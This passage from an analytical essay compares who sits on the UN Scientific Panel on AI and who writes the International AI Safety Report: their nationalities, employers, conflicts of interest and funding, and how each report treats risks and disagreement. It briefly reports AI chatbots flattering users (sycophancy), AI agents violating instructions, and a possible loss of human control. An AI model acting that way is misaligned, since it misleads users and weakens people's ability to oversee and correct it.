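
Members from Africa are the most likely to work outside their own countries. Tegawendé Bissyandé of Burkina Faso is a professor in Luxembourg, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton, Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt is at ETH Zürich, and Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. Only Vukosi Marivate of South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda work in their own countries. Across the whole panel, 15 members are nationals of European countries (including Russia), the United States or Canada, but at least 20 work in those places.

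A Senegalese and a Latvian who both teach at Princeton attend the same seminars and can use the same computing budget, so they probably add less variety on technical questions than their nationalities suggest. Counting members by workplace, however, can understate variety, because scientists abroad may keep close ties with home. For example, Bissyandé co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso, and Orji is a fellow of the African Academy of Sciences.

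Members who work in their home countries may still have studied in the United States or Britain. Five of the biographies name the university where the member took a doctorate, and all five universities (Tulane, MIT, Stanford, University College London and Oxford) are in those two countries. One of these five members is Mexican and another is South Korean. People may be more likely to mention a famous foreign university than a local one, so this is only weak evidence about the other 35.

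Princeton reached the limit of two members per affiliation, with Dieng and Aleksandra Korolova. ETH Zürich did too if Bernhard Schölkopf is counted there, as his UN biography suggests. The International AI Safety Report instead lists him under an institute in Tübingen. Using that affiliation would place him in his native Germany and reduce the number of members working abroad from 13 to 12. Different coding rules would change these totals by about one or two at most.

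### Who employs them

The same kind of count is possible for the 2026 Safety Report, in which Bengio and colleagues list 33 writers, excluding the chair, and 24 senior advisers, with their affiliations.

| Main employer | UN Scientific Panel | Safety Report writers | Safety Report senior advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 26 | 14 | 17 |
| Research institute or public research body | 3 | 4 | 4 |
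| Organisation specialising in AI safety, governance or forecasting | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Other think tank or non-profit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Company | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Government agency | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| None given, or "Independent" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 33 | 24 |

Academics hold nearly two-thirds of the seats on the UN panel. Eight members work for companies, four of them at large American technology firms: Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce. Tony Oweke names the same four in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations and doubts that the panel can be insulated from the industry while they are on it. The other four work for the Russian bank Sberbank, a Spanish quantum-computing company, a firm called CoastGIS, and Ressa's news site, Rappler. No member works for OpenAI or Anthropic.

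Counting members by employer misses some commercial ties. Tuka Alhanai, who teaches in Abu Dhabi, is a founding partner of an AI services firm. Piotr Sankowski of Warsaw co-founded another company, and Jian Wang, who now directs a Chinese public laboratory, founded Alibaba's cloud business. Savarese is also a Stanford professor and could have appeared in the university row if the UN had listed his posts in the other order.

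The largest difference between the two assessments is in the third row. Almost a third of the Safety Report's writers work for organisations that specialise in AI and its dangers or prospects, such as SaferAI, Apollo Research, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Forethought, which supplied two writers. The UN panel has none, although Bengio is co-president of one, LawZero, alongside his university post. The difference probably comes from how the two bodies recruit. A chair looking for people who can write about loss of control over AI will find many at these organisations, because few university departments hire for the subject. These writers know the literature on extreme risks very well, but most of them, like the British taskforce's recruits from similar organisations, probably thought the risks were serious before they took the job.

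The writers also work in fewer places. Among those with a named employer, apparently only Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing, works for an organisation based outside Europe and North America. Four of the 24 senior advisers do, at universities in Brazil, Chile and China. On the UN panel, at least 12 members work in Africa, Asia or Latin America. The UN's open call with regional criteria therefore produced a much wider spread of workplaces than one chair's choice did, even though some of the panel's members had moved away from their home regions.

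The experts' employers have their own funders. Epoch AI, where one of the writers works, built FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics problems, with funding from OpenAI. Bissyandé and Nakatumba-Nabende are research partners of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body. Neither fact is discreditable. Counting the independent sources of money behind 40 or 33 experts would require many more facts like these, and no appointing body has collected them in one place.

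### Companies as reviewers

None of the writers or senior advisers of the 2026 Safety Report works for a company. Bengio and colleagues list 18 companies among the reviewers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Digital Umuganda. Excluding company employees from the writing is probably right because the report assesses the companies' products, but it means that nobody drafting it has current inside knowledge of how a leading laboratory trains and tests its models.

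Of the roughly 30 civil-society organisations the report lists as reviewers, five also employ one of its writers: SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the Alan Turing Institute and the Carnegie Endowment. A writer's colleague can still be a severe critic, but outsiders should count such a review as less independent than one from an organisation with no writer on the team. The civil-society list also includes NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, and the informal reviewers include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google.

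### Officials on the advisory panel

The Expert Advisory Panel has a quite different membership. The list the UK government published in July 2025 has 33 seats, two of them awaiting a nomination. Of the 31 people named, 18 work for a ministry, a state agency or an international organisation. Seven are researchers at universities or research bodies, two are company executives, and three lead national AI committees or centres that are hard to classify. The remaining member is South Korea's nominee, whose listed job title is identical to the Nigerian nominee's, presumably by mistake.

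Officials may have scientific expertise. Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom each sent a chief science adviser, and people in such posts are usually scientists. Others were there for different reasons. The American nominee, who was still on the list at that point, was a deputy general counsel at the Commerce Department, and the Turkish nominee ran a ministry's department for the European Union and foreign relations. They may be better qualified than a professor to judge whether a finding would cause trouble for a government.

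Bengio and colleagues write that "over 100 independent experts" guided the 2026 edition of the Safety Report, including the governments' nominees. If the panel had roughly the same make-up by then as in July 2025, more than half of its members worked for a government or an international body. The report's writers were independent of those governments, which matters more, but most of the nominees were not, so their number is not a reason to be more confident that the findings are true.

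### The same names on several lists

Nine people hold or held a role in at least two of the three international efforts.

| Person | UN Advisory Body, 2023 to 2024 | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | | Chair | Co-chair |
| Teresa Ludermir | | Senior adviser | Member |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | | Senior adviser | Member |
| Balaraman Ravindran | | India's nominee, July 2025 | Member |
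| Amandeep Gill | Member | UN's nominee, July 2025 | Coordinates the secretariat |
| Hiroaki Kitano | Member | Japan's nominee, July 2025 | |
| Yi Zeng | Member | China's nominee, July 2025 | |
| Alondra Nelson | Member | Senior adviser | |
| Marietje Schaake | Member | Senior adviser | |

None of the Advisory Body's 39 members got a seat on the Scientific Panel, though Gill has a role in running its secretariat. The Advisory Body had included executives from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, as well as ministers and campaigners. The turnover suggests that the UN took seriously the difference between a policy group and a scientific one, or at least that former members did not apply or were not selected.

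Only four of the panel's 40 members have a role in the Safety Report, but one of them, Bengio, chairs one assessment and co-chairs the other. He also sits on the EU's scientific panel and on the advisory board for the British institute's grants. Two of his colleagues on the EU panel, Miles Brundage and its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, were informal reviewers of the Safety Report, as was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead California's working group. A minister who hears the same warning from the panel, the Safety Report, the EU panel and the California group may think each reached it separately, even though some of the same people contributed to more than one of them.

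When the two international assessments reach the same conclusion, they have not reached it entirely separately, but shared members may be the smaller part of the reason. Both survey the same published research, so a flaw in an influential paper could enter both even if they had no members in common. Overlap adds to this mainly in matters of judgement, such as which papers deserve prominence. It also has advantages, because someone who has already been through one assessment knows where the evidence is limited and which reviewers are useful, and Ludermir and Schölkopf can tell the UN panel when it is about to repeat work. Reserving the chair of one body for someone without a leading role in the other would keep most of these advantages and remove much of the dependence between the two.

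Gill's case raises a separate issue because he is an official. He sat on the body that proposed the Scientific Panel, and his office helped screen its applicants and coordinates its secretariat. Nothing suggests he misused any of these roles, but having the same person involved at each stage could make a flaw in the original proposal harder to notice.

### What members must declare

A conflict of interest is a circumstance, such as a salary or a shareholding, that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does. When negotiators made disclosure compulsory for the UN panel, they also narrowed the wording of the requirement. The earlier June draft (UN, 2025) covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. The 24 June version (UN, 2025) dropped those adjectives, and the resolution (UN General Assembly, 2025) did not restore them. Members who think an interest looks bad but could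 not influence them might now conclude that they need not declare it.

The resolution does not bar anyone for having an interest. The EU's rule is stricter, and a recital in European Commission (2025) extends it to providers of any AI system. Under that rule, the four employees of American technology firms could not sit on the UN panel, and several members with smaller companies might have to leave too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed something similar for the UN in May 2025, with experts who had no direct ties to industry or government. That would have excluded some of the few members who see from the inside how large companies develop and sell AI. Admitting four such members and publishing their interests seems defensible, since the other 36 can outvote them, but the UN has not published those interests.

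When he announced the list, Guterres said that members would serve "independent of any government, company, or institution", according to the UN's transcript of his press conference. This is clear enough as a rule that no employer may instruct them, but it overstates how independent their circumstances are. Meta pays Nickel's salary, and Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office.

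According to the United Nations' account of the Assembly vote, the only member whose interests came up was the Russian nominee, whom Ukraine's representative described as managing a state-owned bank. The panel's only Russian is Andrei Neznamov. According to his UN biography, he is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, a senior post in one part of a state-controlled bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Ukraine therefore seems to have overstated his position but was right about his ties. Ukraine is at war with Russia and had every reason to object, but those ties are public. The UN's summary records no complaint about the members from Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta or Salesforce, although their employers have a far more direct stake in the panel's conclusions about AI.

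### Who pays for the panel

The resolution required the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources. At the same press conference, a South African journalist pointed out that the UN was running out of money and asked how it would pay for the panel. Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to find funding.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (2026) lists the panel's donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund. Tucker and colleagues describe the last as a private fund rooted in technology-sector wealth. They object that the panel does not disclose the amounts, the split between money and help in kind, or any conditions attached to either. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. A note on their own article discloses that its publisher, Tech Policy Press, has also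 received a grant from Omidyar.

Spain has the most connections to the panel. It led the negotiations jointly with Costa Rica, offered to host the first in-person meeting, and helped to fund the panel. Four members are German, Japanese or Spanish nationals, which is unremarkable on a panel with 37 nationalities, and a government that believes in a project will naturally both negotiate for it and fund it. But if Germany, for example, supplied most of the money and could withdraw it, members might hesitate over a finding that embarrassed the German government. Outsiders can't tell whether that is a realistic worry without knowing the amounts.

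Tucker and colleagues propose pooled contributions, so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work, and a standing committee that could make members step aside from certain topics. The committee would do more to address members' own interests. For example, Nickel works for Meta, which releases models for anyone to download. A recusal rule would settle whether he should draft a passage on such models, whereas disclosing his employer does not. The World Health Organization has experts disclose their interests before each meeting and report, and doing the same here would at least raise the question at the right time.

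A more serious accusation came on 25 September 2026, when Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. The headline names OpenAI and Anthropic and presents the UN as having acknowledged "conflicts". Byline Times is the only source for both the allegation and the UN's answer, so both deserve some caution. A UN official who accepts that members have conflicts of interest may be conceding wrongdoing, or may only be describing what the resolution already expects candidates to declare. Such ties are also indirect, since a philanthropist who once backed an AI company may have no say over a scientist whose institute he supports, and may even be paying for research into the company's faults.

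If the UN had published every member's declaration in February, readers in September could have checked whether members had already disclosed the ties. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, written for study panels that national academies convene, warns that allegations of conflicts of interest can undermine reports from even fully competent panels. Keeping declarations secret increases this risk, because the panel cannot show that a member had already disclosed the tie in question.

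Knowing someone's employer is still useful when the person is candid about it. At an event in New York four days before that article, Barral responded to a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade by saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A listener who knew that she works for Google DeepMind could reasonably discount the remark. But Ressa, who has no such employer, criticised the same kind of talk at the event, and Bengio, who has warned of catastrophe himself, asked for a rational discussion that includes the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. Their agreement on tone is a reason to discount her remark less.

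Technology companies also have a route to the UN through the AI for Good Global Commission, convened by the ITU, one of the three UN bodies that screened the panel's applicants. Microsoft's president is a member and Salesforce's chief executive is a co-chair, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. Both companies therefore have an employee on the scientific panel and a leader on the political commission. The EU, by contrast, keeps industry off its scientific panel and gives it a separate forum.

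### Comparison with climate authors and congressional witnesses

Claudia Ho-Lem, Hisham Zerriffi and Milind Kandlikar (2011) examined the nationality of authors across the first four IPCC assessments. Nearly half of the world's countries, all of them developing, had never had an author, and Europeans and North Americans made up more than three-quarters of authors. Countries with larger and richer populations, more university graduates and English as a language supplied more authors. The IPCC has since become more balanced. It said 44% of the authors it first selected for its Sixth Assessment came from developing countries or economies in transition.

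The UN's AI panel began with a much better geographic balance than the early IPCC, with only 15 of its 40 members from Europe and North America by nationality. The comparison somewhat favors the panel, because its size and nationality limit prevent it from being as unbalanced as the early IPCC was. The Safety Report's writers can be that unbalanced, and by workplace they are considerably less balanced than the IPCC's authors were.

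Esteve Corbera, Laura Calvet-Mir, Hannah Hughes and Matthew Paterson (2016) traced where contributors to the IPCC's Fifth Assessment volume on limiting climate change had trained and worked, and who had published with whom. American and British institutions dominated their training. A small number regularly wrote together, and almost none came from the humanities. The study concluded that recruiting from more countries may not widen the range of viewpoints as much as assumed, because authors from different countries often shared the same training and career paths.

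This is the best evidence on whether a regional quota lowers the correlation between members' errors, and it is discouraging. But it concerns climate policy, where a few schools of economic modelling were influential. The UN's AI panel draws on more varied fields, and its members include a philosopher, a journalist, a specialist in children's rights and a physicist who measures space radiation. Nobody seems to have repeated the exercise for AI. The publication records of the panel's 40 members are public, so a researcher could do it in a few weeks.

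Hughes and Paterson (2017) then asked which authors of the same volume had the most power to define the subject. They used the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea of a field, in which people compete for the authority to say what counts as knowledge, and argued that a fairly small group of well-connected and experienced authors was at its centre. Newcomers from countries with few authors took part but had less influence. If the same is true of AI, Bengio's several roles matter more than the number of people who share them.

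For legislatures, the largest count is *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Pamela Ban, Ju Yeon Park and Hye Young You, published in the *American Political Science Review*. It covers 74,082 US congressional committee hearings between 1960 and 2018 and 755,540 witnesses, about ten per hearing. The researchers classified witnesses by type of organisation and measured how much analytical information each type provided. The mix of witnesses varied over time and between committees. Partisan considerations affected how much committees turned to outsiders and which ones they chose, so invitations to testify partly reflect what committees wanted to hear.

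There seems to be no comparable published count for hearings on AI. The two Senate hearings of 2023 described earlier had three company executives and three academics between them, but two hearings are too few to generalize from, and hearings on deepfakes or on AI in agriculture would have drawn different people. Congress publishes witness lists, which could be used to count whether executives have become more or less common since Washington's AI policy changed in 2025.

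### From presence to influence

These totals measure who is present, and they can show that a rule was kept, that a group is missing, or that two bodies are less separate than they appear. It is much harder to find out whether any member changed the text.

The Safety Report's list is more informative than most because it separates lead writers, chapter leads, core writers and the wider writing group. But it does not link names to passages, so readers cannot tell whether the ten writers from specialist organisations drafted the pages on loss of control or those on the labour market. It also does not show whether a senior adviser rewrote a chapter or only skimmed it. The UN panel's members chose their own working groups, so its membership list shows even less about who wrote what.

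The IPCC publishes its drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses, so scholars can follow a disputed sentence through successive drafts and see whose objection prevailed. Tucker and colleagues ask the UN panel for much the same. Publishing such records would make some volunteers more guarded, and a small secretariat would have to prepare them every year. Releasing them a few months after each report, as the IPCC does once its work is finished, would avoid the worst of both problems.

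Even complete records would miss some kinds of influence. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel's claims about what AI systems can do rely heavily on evidence, including benchmark scores, from developers and organisations close to them. OpenAI and Anthropic have no one among the 40 members or the 33 writers, but both assessments have to rely on what such companies choose to measure and publish.

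## What the panels' reports emphasise and how they treat disagreement

Bengio led the second full Safety Report, published in February 2026, and co-chaired the UN panel that published a preliminary report in July. The two reports still give quite different impressions of what the risks are and how sure anyone is about them. Outsiders cannot tell who wrote which passage of either report.

### What the Safety Report dropped

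Early editions covered a wide range of AI risks. Bengio wrote in a post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the 2024 interim edition took "a broad view on AI safety", from biased output and disinformation to environmental damage and loss of control. The 2025 edition also covered privacy and copyright. For 2026, Bengio and colleagues dropped privacy, copyright, bias and environmental impacts to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI.

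Bengio gives two reasons for the narrower scope in his foreword. Uncertainty about frontier risks is high, which makes careful analysis of them especially useful, and a narrower report would complement other assessments, including the UN panel's. The 2024 rules made scope the chair's decision. His team also cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments said that particular safety risks arise at the frontier. But the declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy, so it would have supported the broader scope just as well.

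Dividing the work makes sense, since two panels need not review the same research on biased algorithms. But the General Assembly did not appoint the UN panel until the month the Safety Report came out, so Bengio's team had to guess what the panel would cover. They were mostly right. The UN panel discusses bias and privacy under human rights, and energy and water use under the environment. But it mentions copyright only twice in passing, once because investors want legal clarity about training data and once in a list of laws that may need to adapt. Neither 2026 report offers much assessment of how AI companies use copyrighted work.

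According to its contents list, the Safety Report has 51 pages on eight kinds of risk. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, gets eight pages, the most of any. Labour markets get five. Page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, because contested subjects need more explanation than settled ones, but they show where the writers put their effort.

India hosted the summit at which Bengio presented the report, and its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword with a different emphasis. He writes that AI safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. He also lists concentration of power among the subjects the report reviews, although the contents list has no section on it.

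### Seven domains

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI divides its findings into seven domains. Loss of control does not have one.

| Domain | Pages | What the panel writes there about losing control |
|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | Nothing directly |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | Nothing |
| Economic implications | 1 | Nothing |
| Security, systems and environment | 3 | Names it as one of four prominent risks when AI behaviour diverges from human goals |
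| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Nothing |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 | Nothing |
| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | Notes that reliable methods for keeping control remain underdeveloped |

The page counts run from the start of one domain to the start of the next, and include diagrams and boxed examples.

The panel also sets out eight general findings before the domains. Loss of control is the first of nine points under the finding on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act on their own towards a goal. Two findings concern inequality between countries and languages, and another concerns human rights. Labour gets little space as a domain, but it reappears in the finding on inequality and in the panel's list of gaps in the evidence.

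Loss of control is much more prominent in the executive summary, the part ministers are most likely to read. One of its three main paragraphs on risk covers catastrophic outcomes, and most of that paragraph is about control. The panel writes there that "there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". On its web page for the report, the UN says the panel's central warning is that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities. A reader of the summary and a reader of the whole report could therefore disagree about what the panel considers most important.

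### How the reports record disagreement

The 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* stated openly that experts disagreed. According to the summary on the UK government's page for the report, experts disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid, and researchers debated whether AI had made real advances in causal reasoning. Experts also had "different views on the risk of humanity losing control". A minister could not learn from the summary how many experts held each view.

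The UN panel has a mandate to document both consensus and disagreement. In its disclaimer it calls the report a broad consensus and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "not unanimous". Tucker and colleagues quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that all 40 members rejected something, whereas the actual wording only allows them to.

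The Safety Report has a broader disclaimer, under which the text need not represent the views of any individual writer or adviser, or even of the chair. Such clauses are common and probably necessary, because 40 people would struggle to finish a report if each had to accept every sentence. But a particular sentence therefore can't be cited as the opinion of all 40 experts, since some of them may not have supported it.

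Readers also cannot see which outside comments changed the text. On its page for the 2025 edition, the UK government says there was "no industry or government influence over the content". The page also says that the writers considered feedback from reviewers, including industry leaders, and used it where needed. The claim of no influence seems true if it means that no company or government could insist on a change, but reviewers could still influence the text by persuading the writers.

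The UN panel reports disagreement in some fields, and does so well in economics. It contrasts a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with a scenario in which output rises tenfold and real wages fall sharply. It also compares an American study, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by about 15% relative to others, with Danish data that show almost no effect.

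The panel is much less forthcoming about disagreement over loss of control. It writes that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and does not mention researchers who think the danger is remote. It then lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions, including productivity, jobs, the environment and the effectiveness of governance, but not loss of control. The panel offers the seven only as examples, but a newcomer might well conclude that scientists are surer about losing control of AI than about its effect on jobs.

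One innocent explanation is that economists publish numerical forecasts, which are easy to compare. Researchers who study loss of control more often publish experiments in which a model misbehaves, and they disagree about what those experiments imply for the future. That kind of disagreement takes more work to describe fairly, and the panel had only four months between its first meeting and publication.

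### The complaint about priorities

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden published their criticism a week after the report. They questioned why the panel had emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk and given much less attention to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. They wrote that this emphasis mirrors "the research agendas of some of the Panel's most prominent members". They did not doubt those members' integrity, but they objected that the panel had not explained how it chose and ranked its subjects, so readers could not tell whether the emphasis was a considered judgement or just a result of who was on the panel.

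The complaint is fair about the executive summary but not about the report as a whole, which gives far more space to rights, languages, children and unequal access than to catastrophe. The report does use members' own research, but on both sides of the divide that Tucker and colleagues describe. Its claims about how few of the world's 7,000 languages AI serves draw heavily on a 2026 paper co-written by panel member Anna Korhonen, and it also cites Tuka Alhanai's work on African languages. It adapts a diagram by Bernhard Schölkopf and a colleague to explain why fluent text may be false.

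It also cites Bengio's Safety Report at least seven times, including for the "evidence dilemma". A minister who reads about this dilemma in both reports is therefore reading the same argument twice. Experts naturally cite work they know, including their own, so the panel should explain its choices, as Tucker and colleagues ask.

Their second objection is that the panel smoothed over disagreement. They want it to publish a threshold for consensus, explain what happens to minority positions, and use calibrated terms for its confidence, as the IPCC does when it reserves "very likely" for probabilities of at least 90%. The panel already presents competing findings clearly in its discussion of economics. It could do the same for loss of control by describing the experiments that worry some members and explaining why others are less worried.

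### Evidence from the companies

Tucker and colleagues' third complaint is that the panel is inconsistent. It warns that developers largely design the safety tests of their own models and that assurance depends mostly on the developers' goodwill, but it then relies heavily on developers' evidence without explaining how it corrects for this.

The clearest case is a long boxed passage about cyberattacks. Much of it comes from Anthropic's own accounts of its Mythos model, including the discovery of a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. There may be little other evidence, because the company has withheld the model from the public. The panel also cites Mozilla, which reported that its monthly security fixes to Firefox rose from between 20 and 30 in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. That figure deserves more trust, because Mozilla knows how many bugs it fixed and doesn't sell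 the model. For trends in general capability, the panel draws on Epoch AI and METR, a non-profit that tests models.

Using company evidence is better than ignoring it. The panel could mark any figure that comes from the company whose product it describes, so that a minister would not need to check the references.

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the panel of dwelling on untested governance frameworks instead of laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act. They fear this will encourage governments to intervene at their own discretion, as in June 2026, when an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. This criticism seems overstated, because the panel writes that "Most instruments needed already exist; the open question is how to apply them" and mentions the European duty to report serious incidents.

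### A definition without developers

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, objects to the panel's definition of AI in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026). He compares it with earlier official definitions:

| Source | Wording about people or purpose |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems work towards "human-defined objectives" and people design them to operate with some autonomy |
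| OECD, 2023 | Objectives may be "explicit or implicit"; the reference to design is gone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives as in the OECD's 2023 text; the reference to design returns |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act"; neither objectives nor design appears |

Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out designers leads to policy that holds no one responsible. He points to the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them. He replies that companies trained the chatbots in a way that strengthened this habit, and that executives decided to release them. He thinks the definition reflects Bengio's concern with systems that behave in ways their designers did not expect. He also thinks warnings about such systems serve the industry by advertising how powerful its products are.

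He is right about the sentence on sycophancy, which the panel could easily rewrite with the companies as its subject. His explanation of the cause is weaker. The OECD had dropped "human-defined" more than two years before the General Assembly appointed the panel, and machine-learning researchers of every opinion commonly describe systems as learning from experience. His essay offers no evidence about who drafted the definition. The panel also assigns responsibility to developers elsewhere, writing that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable" and that private firms make many decisions about training data and safeguards internally.

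Salvaggio found that a bullet point on page 38 blames harm on design and deployment decisions, but other bodies are more likely to copy a definition than that bullet point. The panel would lose nothing by restoring a few words about who designs these systems and for what purpose.

### What Bengio and other members have said

The panel's members do not seem to have answered these essays directly. According to Mila, Bengio's institute, the co-chairs had described the report at its launch as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those of countries that build no leading AI. Bengio had spoken earlier about the difficulty of reaching scientific consensus on AI's risks. Digital Watch's *Why science matters in global AI governance* reports that he compared the subject with climate science, where uncertain but catastrophic outcomes still call for policymakers' attention.

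The climate comparison is a good answer to the complaint about priorities, because a small chance of an enormous loss can deserve prominence. It does not answer the complaint about smoothing over disagreement, since a panel can take an uncertain catastrophe seriously and still report how many of its experts doubt it. Joëlle Barral criticised talk about extinction in September, which suggests that members disagree about the subject, although nothing in the July text shows this.

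The panel responds to the critics better in its plans than in its statements so far. It promises short thematic reports on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, all of which concern existing harms or rules. It has not announced a report on loss of control.

### What AI researchers think

Surveys of researchers not chosen by governments can help test whether the panels reflect the wider field. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors from leading AI conferences and journals since 2016. In September 2026 it published the results of its 2024 survey in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and summed up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The answers were about two years old by then, a long time in this field. AI Impacts calls the survey the largest of its kind at the time, though its own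 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents.

The 2023 survey, which provides the clearest figures on catastrophe, asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 1,321 people who received and answered this version of the question, the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). A minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean far above the median. At least half of the respondents considered the danger unlikely, though few people would accept a 5% chance of such an outcome from any other technology.

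This fits the 2024 Safety Report's statement that experts have different views better than it fits the UN panel's unqualified warning. On other subjects, the UN panel's views are close to the field's. More than half of the 2023 respondents thought misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each justified substantial or extreme concern, and all three are prominent in the panel's report. Respondents also broadly supported giving more priority to research that reduces AI's risks.

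Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. Most groups responded at similar rates, but worried researchers within each group may still have been more likely to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was in the range of 40% to 60%, about ten times the researchers' figure. The wording and date differed slightly, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried to begin with. Selection may similarly skew a panel whose chair recruits writers from organisations that specialise in AI's dangers.

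Answers also depend on wording. AI Impacts asks similar questions in several ways because it found that apparently unimportant choices change the results. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about all occupations becoming fully automatable, they reached 50% only in 2116, although the two descriptions sound almost equivalent. A panel that quoted only one of these dates would be choosing an emphasis, perhaps without noticing.

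The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a survey of 475 respondents in March 2025. About three-quarters thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up existing approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches human abilities across the board. The UN panel expects new kinds of system as well as larger ones, so the survey doesn't contradict it. But the results suggest that many researchers would want the panel to qualify its description of the field as advancing "ultimately" towards self-improving systems. Respondents might answer differently now, after more than a year of rapid progress.

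The UN panel describes rapid AI progress but leaves out experts' slower forecasts. It reports that the length of software tasks AI can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on a survey that began in April 2026, when the best model could complete tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. At the panel's rate, task length would reach eight hours during 2027, after about 2.4 doublings. The median expert in the survey gave a 50% chance of reaching eight hours by 2030. Either those experts expect progress to slow or they had not followed the trend closely.

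### Ranking the risks

A second type of survey asks specialists to compare risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They rated dangerous capabilities highest for expected severity over the next five years, followed by competition between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information.

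This ranking supports parts of both assessments. The Safety Report gives cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation seven pages each. The UN panel has more on concentrated power, which the Safety Report's contents list omits. Experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophe after practical countermeasures, including environmental harm and unemployment with inequality. On severity alone, the environment would have had a strong claim to stay in the Safety Report, but Bengio's stated reasons for dropping it were uncertainty and the division of labour.

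Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A single very large hurricane can cause losses that large, so an expert could give catastrophic environmental harm a high probability without expecting anything like the end of civilisation.

The study isn't a fully independent check on the panels either. Its co-authors include six of the Safety Report's 33 writers and Aleksandra Korolova of the UN panel, and many co-authors were also respondents. Of the 826 invited people whose responses the researchers tracked, only about 20% finished all the rounds.

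However, Saeri and colleagues publish their anonymous data, which neither official panel has done, so outsiders can see how far the experts disagree about each risk. Official panels could collect members' private ratings in the same way and print the spread beside the agreed text. That would protect members who disagree with the chair and show whether the agreed text leaves out a disagreement.

None of these surveys asked about the panels' own statements, so any comparison has to rely on answers to somewhat different questions. People who publish at AI conferences are also the wrong people to ask about some subjects, since they may know little about labour markets, child development or human rights law, which fill much of the UN report. Somebody could take 20 claims from the two reports, put each to a random sample of researchers in the relevant field, and publish the share who agree. This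 would cost little compared with either panel, and it would show which claims have broad support and which depend mainly on who wrote the reports.

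## Whether appointed experts judge better than others

A survey can show that a panel agrees with its field, but the whole field may be wrong. To learn whether appointed experts judge better than other people, researchers have to record what the experts say and compare it with what turns out to be true. They have done this for biologists, political commentators, climate panels and AI forecasters, but rarely for people appointed by a government.

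### Standing and accuracy

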